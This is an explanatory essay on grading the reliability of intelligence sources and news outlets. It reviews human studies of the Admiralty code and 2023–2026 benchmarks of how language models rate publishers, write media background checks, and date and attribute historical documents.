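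In another of Samet's tasks, the officers knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps and had one report naming each. They had to pick the likelier target from the reports' codes alone, for example A3 against C1. In all 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The officers chose the camp whose report had the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

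The officers also estimated the probability that a report with a given code was true. The averages were 81% for B2, 75% for E1 and 38% for A5. One step down the number scale lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the letter scale by about 7. The officers largely agreed on the order of the 25 codes without an F or a 6, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of officers. They disagreed on what probabilities the words meant. Their interpretations of both "possibly true" and "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%.

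Samet considered each officer's interpretations fairly consistent. Kelly and colleagues report a less favourable result from Samet's research, based on comparing the officers' choices between camps with their probability estimates. An officer who chose A3 over C1 should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the officers either gave the two codes equal probabilities or contradicted their own choice, and the great majority did so at least some of the time. This result may understate the inconsistency, because Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers.

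Most of the captains blamed officers for any problems with the code, and Samet blamed the scales. Both views have some merit. The captains got only 64% on a quiz about the wording of the grades. But even if they had remembered the wording better, they could not have known from it what probability the grader meant by "possibly true."

### Mismatched grades

When the two halves of a code conflict, the reader has to decide how much weight to give each. Kelly and colleagues studied this with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw codes without reports and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the questions twice.

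The analysts rated E1 more accurate than A5, which fits Samet's finding that the number counts for more. But the difference was small, and it disappeared in the milder mismatches, A3 against C1 and C5 against E3. The public showed no clear preference on accuracy in any pair. When asked about trustworthiness, however, the analysts gave the higher rating to the code with the better letter in all three pairs, and the public did so in two, although the question was about the information and not its source. Two people could therefore read A5 the same way and still rate it differently, because one was thinking of accuracy and the other of trust.

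Samet's officers had given the number much more weight, perhaps partly because they were judging a concrete event, an attack on a camp, whereas Kelly and colleagues showed their participants only the codes. The label for grade 1 may also have contributed, since Samet's officers read "confirmed by other sources", which sounds close to proof, and the later participants read "completely credible".

Mismatched grades might also make a reader less consistent from one occasion to the next, but the evidence depends on how consistency is measured. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same code twice gave closer answers for matching codes such as A1 and E5 than for A5 and E1. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring method had produced this result. Matching codes tend to attract answers near the ends of the probability scale, where the earlier measure of error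 tends to be lower. When they used a measure that is slightly harsher on extreme answers, the pattern changed, and their analysts were least consistent on the matching codes and most consistent on the mild mismatches. The original pattern also disappeared from the 2023 data under the new measure.

A fairer test compares codes with similar average estimates. C3 is a matching code, but its estimates fall near the middle of the scale, as they do for A5 and E1. In the 2023 data, the analysts were more consistent on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 was small enough to be due to chance. The study had only 57 analysts, so it is still unclear whether mismatches make readers less consistent.

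### What independence should mean

NATO tells graders that reliability and credibility "must be considered independently of each other", an instruction that can be read in two ways, only one of which is sensible. Two thirds of the officers in Samet's study said they could not consider the two independently.

Ten of Samet's officers took it to mean that one grade gives no information about the other. That cannot be right if the letters are useful, because an A source must then be more likely than an E source to send a true report. Analysts keep a record of a source's past reports because sources with good records are more likely to be right next time.

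The sensible meaning is that the grader should base each half of the code on separate evidence, the letter on the source's record and the number on how well the report fits everything else. Otherwise the same evidence counts twice. Suppose other evidence puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 1, and the source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the grader has already allowed for the source's record in choosing the number, and the reader allows for it again on seeing the letter, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, without any new evidence.

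The definitions do not prevent this, because they include no instruction to ignore the source's record when assigning the number. They also include no rule for how the reader should combine the letter and the number.

### Confirmation and specialised sources

Another fault of grade 1 is that it uses a different criterion from grades 2 to 5. Those grades run from probable to improbable, but grade 1, "confirmed by other sources", describes where the support comes from. Samet asked what a grader should do when a few sources confirm one another's account of something highly improbable. Such a report qualifies for a 1 because other sources confirm it and for a 5 because it contradicts what analysts already know. Conversely, a claim with overwhelming support from a single set of photographs could not get a 1 if no second source had reported it.

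The grader also has to know whether the other sources are independent. NATO's current definition requires independence, but a 2003 version accepted information from "another source" than the existing information. Three chroniclers who copied one another would meet that condition. Even under the stricter wording, an officer with three similar messages and a few minutes to grade them may be unable to tell whether they all came from the same informant.

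The letter has a different weakness because it averages over everything a source has ever reported. A dock worker may be right about nearly every ship that leaves the harbour but repeat empty gossip about the government. A single B would make the gossip look more reliable than it is. Samet suggested rating a source's reliability separately for each kind of information. This would help with the dock worker, but each rating would depend on fewer past reports, and a source who turned to a new subject would start again at F.

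A track record also requires finding out which reports were true, which in intelligence work may take years or never happen. An analyst who relies on the credibility grades in the meantime can end up reasoning in a circle. A source may earn an A because graders thought its reports plausible, and its later reports may then look plausible because of that A.

### Proposals to replace the code

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true. The analyst would estimate it from the source's record, the reports that agree or disagree, and the time, place and general situation. A 70% chance of being true would mean the same thing to every reader, in any language, and a computer could use the figure directly. The service would still keep an internal record of each source. If an analyst knew only who had sent a report, the source's success rate would serve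 as the probability.

A probability can also be checked, because about 70% of the reports that analysts rate at 70% should turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to meet this standard, and recommended training them with regular feedback. The warning is fair, because analysts can still disagree about the evidence even when numbers remove disagreement about what the words mean.

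Icard's logic keeps both scales but gives them different roles. The officer first ranks the possible situations by their plausibility given the other evidence. This ranking gives the message a starting credibility score between 1 and 6, which the source's letter then adjusts to give the final score. The method therefore defines how to combine the two grades, which the original code does not specify, and it fits Samet's finding that officers care more about the number.

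Icard chose this order because it matches what officers do, but that doesn't show that officers are right. The evidence about their habits is also less settled than it was, since analysts in a study by Kelly and colleagues gave the code's two halves roughly equal weight on most questions. A better reason for starting with the other evidence is that a source's record is only an indirect guide to whether a particular report is true.

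Icard also connects the code to a simpler grid that classes the content of a message as true, false or indeterminate, and its source as honest, dishonest or imprecise. A false statement from an honest source is misinformation, and a true statement from a source who meant to deceive is a "subjective lie". The grid makes some distinctions that are unclear in the Admiralty code, but Icard ranks misinformation above the subjective lie. That order makes sense for an officer deciding which sources to keep working with, but it is wrong for someone who needs to know whether a statement is true. The grid also doesn't rate a source's competence separately. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing the grid against the code to see which one people use more reliably.

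The best argument for keeping two grades is that a single figure hides the reason for doubt. Samet's officers gave A5 an average probability of 38% and E3 an average of 40%, but an analyst should respond to them differently, rechecking the evidence that contradicts a trusted source for A5 and looking for a better source for E3. Separate grades also make it easier to correct the files. If an informant turns out to be a fabricator, the service can change the letter on every report he sent and reconsider each one. If the files held only a single probability, such as 70%, they would not show how much of it depended on him.

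Samet partly concedes this by keeping the source records behind the single figure. It is probably better to give the reader the source's record on the subject, the evidence for and against the report, and a probability that combines them. This takes more work than writing B2, and a busy officer in the field might not do it.

### Human grades as labels for AI

Developers need people to supply the grades for training or testing a model, and those grades will be noisy labels, meaning they will contain errors and inconsistencies. Even high agreement with them can be weak evidence that a model judges reliability well. Officers in the 1968 field exercises graded three out of four reports B2, so a model that gave every report B2 would have agreed with them that often.

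Low agreement can be just as misleading. The officers on the intelligence course matched the school's number only about half the time, so a model that always gave the school's answer would have agreed with the officers on only about half the reports. A model trained to copy the officers perfectly would also have matched the school's answer only about half the time.

Averaging ratings from several graders can reduce the noise. In a related task, where people checked intelligence reports against written standards, single ratings were unreliable, but averages over groups of at least three were much more reliable. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If all the graders choose the number to match the letter, their average will have the same fault, and so will a model trained on it.

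## How well models judge a publisher's record

Several organisations grade news outlets much as an intelligence service grades its informants, and researchers test models against these ratings. NewsGuard rates websites as reliable or unreliable based on criteria such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. Media Bias/Fact Check rates how factual each outlet's reporting is and publishes a written report on the outlet. Both judge an outlet's general record, so their ratings correspond to the letter in the Admiralty code, not the number.

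### Rating outlets by name

The simplest test is to give a model an outlet's web address and ask for a grade. Yang and Menczer (2023) did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. In the February 2025 version of their audit, each model rated 7,523 websites from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it did not know the site. The models could not search the web or read the sites, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a list that combines six sets of human ratings.

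*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation between two models was 0.79 on the 3,077 sites that every model rated. The average between a model and the human experts was only 0.50, and no model did better than 0.55. Another version of the paper gives averages of 0.81 and 0.59, a similar gap.

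Yang and Menczer suspect that the nine models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, and that the companies train on much of the same text. If so, the models are like chroniclers who have all read the same book rather than independent witnesses, and their agreement is weak evidence about the outlets.

The larger models in each company's range more often answered −1, the equivalent of an F in the Admiralty code, mostly for less popular sites. Smaller models more often guessed. When Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand, they found that five of the nine models had mistaken aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. In other cases a model failed to identify the site and rated it anyway.

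A model can lack information about an outlet that is famous in its own country. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, tested nine models from the same three companies on the country's 20 most popular outlets. Again, the larger models often declined to rate outlets for lack of information, and the smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

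### Political lean

To check for political bias, Yang and Menczer classified 2,683 outlets as left- or right-leaning according to which party's registered voters shared them more on Twitter. They then subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from each model's rating. For seven of the nine models, the difference was significantly higher for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones.

Adding a single sentence about political identity could change the direction of the models' bias. Every model favoured right-leaning outlets when told that it identified as a Republican, and all but one favoured left-leaning outlets when told that it identified as a Democrat. Telling the models that they identified as Independents removed the bias in five of them and brought all nine closer to the experts than they were with no assigned role. An assistant that adapts to its users' politics could therefore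 give two people different grades for the same newspaper, even though the newspaper's record of accuracy does not depend on the reader's party.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, found a similar slant with a different method. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They were less accurate on the reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each rejected about a third of these. The models made this mistake more often with outlets on the right than with those in the centre or on the left.

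Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training data rather than to partisan preference. They think extremist language and misinformation often occur together there, so a model marks down ordinary conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary. When prompted for the words on a homepage that had decided their rating, the models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for outlets they rated unreliable, which fits this account. The result should be more worrying to anyone who already thinks NewsGuard is too hard on conservative outlets, because the models rated those outlets even more harshly than NewsGuard did.

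### Whether the ratings are a fair yardstick

Rating organisations largely agree with one another, which is one reply to critics who say outlet ratings are themselves political opinions. The list Yang and Menczer used comes from a 2023 study by Hause Lin and colleagues, who compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found them highly consistent. Yang and Menczer also cite an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which ordinary participants' individual ratings followed their ideology, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts.

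These findings make it unlikely that the ratings reflect one organisation's whims, but the organisations could still share a bias, and large groups of readers disagree with the ratings. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 27 American outlets with a survey of how much people trusted them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats and 0.77 for Independents. For Republicans it was −0.47, meaning they tended to trust an outlet more when the website rated it lower.

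Republicans and the website agreed much more, at 0.75, about which way outlets lean. Their disagreement is therefore over trust, which is not quite what the website rates. A reader may distrust an accurate newspaper because of the stories it chooses to cover. Surveys of trust cannot show who is right about accuracy. That would require checking a sample of each outlet's claims.

The complaint that the ratings are Anglophone is harder to answer. Media Bias/Fact Check did fairly well in Germany, where its ratings of 20 outlets correlated at between 0.62 and 0.86 with the views of five of the seven political groups in a survey. The exceptions were the conservative right and people who reject mainstream media. But the survey covered 40 outlets, and Neves and colleagues could find ratings for only half. Agreement between rating organisations doesn't help to judge an outlet that none of them has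 examined. The researchers also warn that the website's scale of political bias was designed for American politics.

Neves and colleagues used the same 47 outlets to test three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B. The correlation between the models' credibility ratings and the website's was 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. These figures are far above Yang and Menczer's 0.50, but the sample was small and consisted of outlets well known enough to appear in a public survey. The website's ratings may also have been in the models' training data. A rating organisation, usually Media Bias/Fact Check, was named in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and occasionally in Llama's. None was named in Mixtral's, but the ratings could still have been in its training data.

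### Remembering a brand

A model can give Reuters a good grade just because it has learned that Reuters has a reputation for being careful. To examine the source, it would have to find out who runs the outlet, who pays for it and what it has got wrong, and adjust the grade accordingly. Both methods lead to the same result for Reuters, but they give different results when a website is new, when a familiar outlet changes owners, or when a forger copies a trusted logo.

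Loru and colleagues found signs that two models were relying on memory when they withheld the homepages and gave the models only the web addresses. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had therefore got most of their answers without reading the homepages. But a homepage may not contain much evidence, since the fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study left unfamiliar sites within seconds to look elsewhere.

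*Brand-as-Memory* isolates the effect by showing image-reading models screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only the name at the top among eight British and American outlets. The models answer yes or no to whether this is "a credible, trustworthy news source". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the study's main model, favoured yes by odds of roughly 550 to 1 under the name of the New York Times, and no by about 100 to 1 under that of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. Showing an outlet's logo without its name in text produced a similar ranking.

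The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. The model also made specific mistakes, such as placing the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror when the website rates the Mirror higher.

A further test used two versions of each article with the same facts. One version cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The outlet's name influenced the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. A badly sourced article under a respected name still got a yes, by about 5 to 1, and a well-sourced article under a disreputable name got a no, by nearly 3 to 1.

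When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model based its answers on the text, and the outlet's name had almost no effect. Instructing it to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's effect on its credibility judgments by 89%.

*Brand-as-Memory* also traces where in the network the judgement forms. The model processes its input through 28 layers in sequence. The experimenters ran it on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet's name, copied its internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the verdict changed to match. Copying an early layer had almost no effect. The effect began at layer 19, and by layer 21 the verdict had reversed. A second model from a different developer showed the same pattern about two thirds of the way through its layers. This is good evidence that the remembered reputation causes the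 verdict and doesn't merely accompany it.

The model was not clearly wrong to give the name so much weight, because the question was about the news *source*, and an outlet's record is a proper basis for answering it. Historians also start from an author's general credibility, but they would object if that reputation decided whether a particular article was sound. The experiment comes close to testing this but does not quite do so. The models were also small, and two of the seven tested gave the sourcing more weight than the name.

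### How models and people went about it

Loru and colleagues also had models and people follow the same procedure for examining an outlet. Each participant chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them by importance. They then looked at the outlet's homepage and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each criterion and decided whether it was reliable. The human participants were 50 Italians with no training in the task. The models were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash working as agents, each of which carried out one step and passed on the result.

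Of the 27 Italian outlets that both the agents and people assessed, the agents identified every one that NewsGuard rates unreliable but also rejected many that it rates reliable. The people's verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people thought reliable.

The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, as a professional fact checker might, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People cared more about whether the language was manipulative and the writing professional, and a competent propagandist can easily do well on both.

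Loru and colleagues nevertheless consider the models' judgement more superficial. They argue that people probably assess accuracy by understanding the content, whereas models rely on associations between words, and they coin the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that results when plausibility replaces verification. The test with bare web addresses gives this argument some support, but the comparison with people gives it very little. That comparison recorded choices and verdicts but not the reasoning behind them, and the people, who supposedly understood the content, did no better than chance.

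The procedure also left out lateral reading, the fact checkers' main method. The ownership criterion covered only whether the site declares its owner. Minimumwage.com, the lobbying site from Wineburg and McGrew's study, could have scored well because it named a research institute.

In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) did let the agents search the web. They told agents built on Gemini and GPT models to disregard anything they already knew about 71 outlets. The Gemini agents ran a search for only 23% of the outlets, and the GPT agents for only 20%. These figures are weak evidence that models tend not to investigate, because the instructions described searching as a fallback and forbade looking for other people's opinions of the outlet, which make up much of what a fact checker would search for.

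### Background checks

Schlichtkrull built a system that does gather outside information. It produces the short notes on ownership, funding and record that improved chatbots' answers in the experiment described earlier, and which Schlichtkrull calls media background checks. The method has four steps:

1. A language model drafts a check from memory, given only the outlet's name.
2. Software runs seven standard searches on matters such as the outlet's funding and bias, and keeps the top 30 results of each.
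3. A smaller model looks through the results for passages that answer a set question, such as who funds the outlet.
4. The language model adds the answers to its draft one at a time.

Without searching, GPT-3.5 correctly described Natural News, an American site that promotes alternative medicine, as owned by Mike Adams and selling health supplements. Its answer after the searches also included the fact that three fact-checking organisations had flagged the site for false information.

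Schlichtkrull scores a generated check by comparing it with the report that Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers wrote on the same outlet. GPT-3.5 uses the report to fill in 42 standard sentences, such as one about the outlet's usual audience, then judges whether the report and the check each support the resulting statements. Fact recall is the share of statements on which the two texts agree, and the error rate is the share that one supports and the other contradicts. A check gets no credit for true information that is missing from the volunteers' report.

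In 2024, GPT-3.5 gave 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with searches. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the test in July 2026 with eight models and 200 outlets. It replaced the live searches with a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents so that other researchers could reproduce the results cheaply.

| Model | Recall from memory | Recall with documents | Error rate with documents |
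|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024 test) | 22.7% | 26.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024 test) | 24.4% | 25.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 28.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.5% | 24.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 24.9% | 26.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.2% |

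Recall stayed between about 23% and 30% over two years, which looks like very slow progress. The scoring partly explains this. When Schlichtkrull scored the volunteers' reports against themselves, they got 84.1% instead of 100%, so a perfect check would fall well short of full marks. The standard sentences also covered only about 60% of the facts in ten reports that Schlichtkrull examined by hand. Most of the missing facts involved more than one link, such as what else an outlet's parent company owns. Minimumwage.com's connection to a public relations firm is a fact of this kind, and a check that uncovered it might get no credit.

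All eight models were small or old by the time of the 2026 test, and none was among the strongest then available. They saw only the passages that an older question-answering model picked from the collection. The collection included pages that the volunteers' reports cite, so much of the evidence was probably there to find. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current assistant would do if it could choose its own searches and read whole pages.

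Checks with low recall can still be useful. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, evaluators preferred GPT-4's answer with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and its answer without one in 26. With a check, the answers' average rating on a five-point scale of how misleading they were fell from 2.58 to 1.57. A check also made it significantly easier for people answering questions from two conflicting documents to decide which to trust.

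GPT-3.5's checks contained only about a quarter of the reference facts. This measure, recall, gives an editor's name the same weight as a history of publishing falsehoods, though a reader deciding whether to believe a health story needs only the history. Schlichtkrull went through ten checks by hand and found that they most often left out names, but they also left out three failed fact-checks.

Obscure outlets remain a problem even when models have documents to draw on. Two members of Nichols and Ousidhoum's team graded 108 of the 2026 checks without knowing which model had written them. Of the checks about local outlets, 71% scored no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. In one check, a model wrote that there was no public record of The Jackson Sun, a Tennessee newspaper, failing a fact-check. That is true of any paper that nobody has checked, and a reader could easily mistake it for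 praise. An honest grader would give the paper an F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged.

A background check also depends on sources that may be unreliable. Schlichtkrull accepts that checking those sources would require further checks without end, and that the method can only build on sources the reader already trusts. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could exploit this by setting up fake websites that review news outlets.

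### When a record changes

A reputation learned in training can also go out of date, as the CDC's did for some doctors when it rewrote its vaccine page. The US Army Research Laboratory has tested whether a model detects when a source becomes less accurate. *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models* (Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2024) built on Zaroukian's earlier experiment about a fictional weatherman. The model, BLOOM, read 30 days of his forecasts, each marked correct or incorrect, then continued the story for day 31. In some versions his accuracy changed on day 16.

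BLOOM handled the simplest change perfectly. When the weatherman was right every day for 15 days and then wrong every day, he was wrong again in all 20 of BLOOM's continuations. BLOOM did worse with gradual evidence. When he was right on 67% of days throughout, he was right in only 35% of BLOOM's continuations, and when his accuracy fell from 67% to 33%, he was right in 20% of them.

The laboratory measured performance by the average gap between the weatherman's recent accuracy and the model's continuations, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The original experiment gave 0.36 and an exact repeat gave 0.44, so 20 runs per pattern were too few for a stable result. Changing the request to ask what the weatherman "likely" or "probably" said narrowed the gap, while "most likely" widened it.

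BLOOM dates from 2022, so its scores don't show how well current models would do. The laboratory also assumed that people would continue the most recent pattern, without testing anyone. And a model can continue a pattern of "correct" and "incorrect" without using it to decide whom to believe. A more direct test would have the weatherman contradict a second forecaster on day 31 and ask the model whether to take an umbrella.

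Real publishers rarely report a daily count of their mistakes. The first sign of decline may be a new owner or the departure of experienced staff. A background check built from recent documents could detect such changes when a model's memory could not. Scoring such a check would require equally recent reference ratings. Neves and colleagues used some German ratings from 2019, citing research that outlets seldom change, but they acknowledge that this may not hold after a change of owner or editorial policy.

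## How well models date, attribute and question a document

Historians have to judge an unsigned charter, or a chronicle whose author left nothing else, from the document itself, because a publisher's record is no help. They start with its date, place and author. Several research groups published tests of how well AI models do this in 2026. The results vary widely, and the top model in a test can still fail a simple question about dates in that test.

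### Which document came first

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. The exam is a useful test because nobody designed it with AI in mind and every question except the essay comes with sources to interpret, such as chronicles, maps, posters and tables. The researchers marked the answers by the official scheme, and an experienced Matura examiner checked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, compared with 44.1% for human candidates.

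In one question from the 2025 paper, models had to pick the earliest of three quoted documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 answered correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so once. The other four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall. They recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order, which shows that a model can recognise a document without dating it correctly. Newer models were not always better, since Grok 4 succeeded and the later Grok 4.20 failed, though a single question is not enough to rank the models.

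Trzoss and colleagues call a related error "source decontextualization". A model makes this error when it treats a source as information about the world without accounting for who wrote it and when. A reader who used the Donation of Constantine to learn about Constantine, without asking who wrote it, would make the same mistake.

The example is a question from the 2024 paper about which of two chronicle fragments described later events. In every attempt, six of the eight models worked out the order by comparing the fragments' contents and ignored the author's circumstances. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, avoided this.

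The example is less clear-cut than the label suggests, because candidates had to refer to information in both fragments to answer a question about the order of the events, so comparing the contents was part of the task. The models' mistake was to do only that. A prompt telling them to establish the author's date and position first might have helped, but the researchers gave no such hints because they wanted to see what a student would get from an ordinary chatbot.

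Models also tended to identify the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. They averaged 42% on a question about whether a text described the fate of a military formation created by a certain treaty, and 46% on one about whether two sources from communist Poland belonged to the same propaganda campaign. Both questions require the reader to work out what each source belongs to before comparing them. The models did best on questions that combined pictures and text, which human candidates found hardest, so an exam's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

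### The language of a period

A model that dates a text by its wording, as Valla did, needs to know how language changes over time. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge in reverse, by giving models a date and a social setting and asking them to write something that fitted. Their 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One question is what *The Theosophical Forum* might have printed in 1903 about the fate of the soul after death.

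To score the answers, Underwood and colleagues trained a small separate model to estimate a passage's date from its language. By its estimates, GPT-4o's passages were on average 79 years too modern, GPT-4.1's 27 years and GPT-6 Astra's four. The newest models can evidently imitate period style well, but the benchmark does not test whether they can date a text they are given.

The models also overdo the period style when they imitate nineteenth-century novels. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the time would not, and the women are exaggeratedly pious. On a scale where genuine period passages average 90, no model's imitations scored above 72.

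Models can also be good at imitating the style of a period but bad at identifying what its words meant. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models on the history of the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for over 1,300 years. Most of the models could not identify how a term's meaning had changed between periods. Yet the same models did well at writing an examination essay in the style of the Qing dynasty, where most of the marks were for following the rules of the genre and avoiding anachronism. These models were from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better on meanings.

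Specialists make mistakes with dates as well. A sample question in the paper gives the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign as 1749, but it was 1781.

### A system built for inscriptions

Historians can use a specialised system instead of a chatbot to date a Latin inscription. Aeneas, which Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network trained on Latin inscriptions. It estimates a date and a Roman province, suggests wording for damaged passages, and lists similar inscriptions. Its dates were on average 13 years from the ranges that historians had assigned, and it chose the right province out of 62 about 72% of the time.

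The researchers also tested Aeneas with 23 historians, who found the inscriptions it listed useful as a starting point for research in 90% of cases. Historians working with Aeneas restored text and identified the province better than either historians or Aeneas did alone.

Aeneas has two advantages over a chatbot in this work. Scholars have already dated a great many inscriptions, so the developers had plenty of labels to train on, and inscriptions use set formulas that vary by period and place. Such formulas let McCullagh put a probability on the letters V.S.L.M. Aeneas also gives historians a list of similar inscriptions to check, rather than only a date. But the labels are scholars' own estimates, so Aeneas will tend to repeat any consistent errors in them. It would also presumably date a skilful forgery to the period the forger was imitating.

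### Two people with one name

Attribution often depends on whether names in different documents refer to the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) builds a test of this from records of the Mongol empire and its neighbours, which spell the same person's name very differently across languages and scripts. Different people can also share a name. For example, only their dates, relatives and political setting distinguish two women called Oghul Qaimish.

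For each pair of names, a model answers "same", "different" or "ambiguous". In the main comparison, the models answered 108 questions first from the names alone and then with a short description of each person. Chen and Zhang based each description on a source that records the name, and left out any statement about whether the two were the same person. Every question has a known answer, so "ambiguous" counts as wrong.

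| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both | Names with wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 87% | 100% | 14–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 81% | 99% | 11–22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 93% | 99% | 1–5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20% | 94% | 100% | 49–50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 94% | 88% | 57–64% |

The low scores for names alone mostly reflect caution. In a larger set of 316 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to decide on 96% and was right on all the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, always answered and was wrong about a third of the time. A historian would prefer Sol's behaviour, although its score is far lower.

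Qwen3-8B did better without the names. When the experimenters put them back, it wrongly merged ten pairs of people it had distinguished by their descriptions alone. The image-reading model in *Brand-as-Memory* made a similar mistake when it gave more weight to a newspaper's name than to the quality of an article's sourcing.

The last column comes from a test in which Chen and Zhang swapped in descriptions of other people. Accuracy fell sharply, so the high scores could not have come from just any historical-sounding text. But the instructions told the models about the swap, so the test does not show whether a model would notice it without being told. A low score is not necessarily bad here. Guessing would score about 50%, so Sol presumably declined to answer nearly every time, which is the right response to evidence about the wrong person.

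Models got near-perfect results with correct descriptions, but a program that only compared the descriptions for similar meaning got 86%. The researchers had also already found a source for each name and extracted the useful facts, which in an archive can take far longer than the final comparison.

### Forgeries and imitations

None of these studies reports how well models detect forged documents. The closest is a side experiment in *Chronologic*. Underwood and colleagues showed each model low-scoring passages it had written in period style, each next to a genuine passage. The models with built-in reasoning picked the genuine passage 71% to 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

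This is encouraging, but the test was easier than Valla's task. The model was given the weaker imitations, along with authentic writing to compare them with. Valla had no such comparison, because there was no authentic decree in which Constantine handed over half the empire. A forger could also produce better imitations. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on historical texts, its passages scored 88 out of 100 on a measure, based on a trained detector, of how closely they resembled authentic writing, while no other model scored above 33.

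Fine-tuning improved the model's period style but led it to make more mistakes of substance. Its score for filling gaps in period texts fell from 66 to 39, and its score for knowledge and inference fell slightly. Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery partly by finding mistakes of that kind. An assistant is more likely to detect a forgery if it checks for them than if it relies on how old the prose sounds.

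### Access and motive

Historians ask whether an author was in a position to know, and the same question applies to each person quoted in a news story. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 models on 43 news articles in which trained students at Santa Clara University had marked 645 statements from sources. For each statement, the models had to give the source's name, type and title, and find any text explaining why the reporter had included that source, such as a mention that the person had witnessed an event or that the law in question affected them.

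The models named the source correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did best at identifying the reporter's reason for including the source, scoring 56%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 28%. The models had little trouble when the reason came directly after the name (for example, that an organisation "studies the issue"), but more trouble when it was implicit or appeared elsewhere in the article.

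The high scores for names somewhat overstate how well the models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 62% of the statements but scored 88% for names, so the name score evidently leaves out the statements the model missed. Models often missed statements without quotation marks. In one article, a university regent "stressed" that she was speaking as an individual and not for the university. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 missed this sentence, and GPT-4.1 picked out a different one about her. A historian would want the missed sentence because it shows in what capacity she was speaking.

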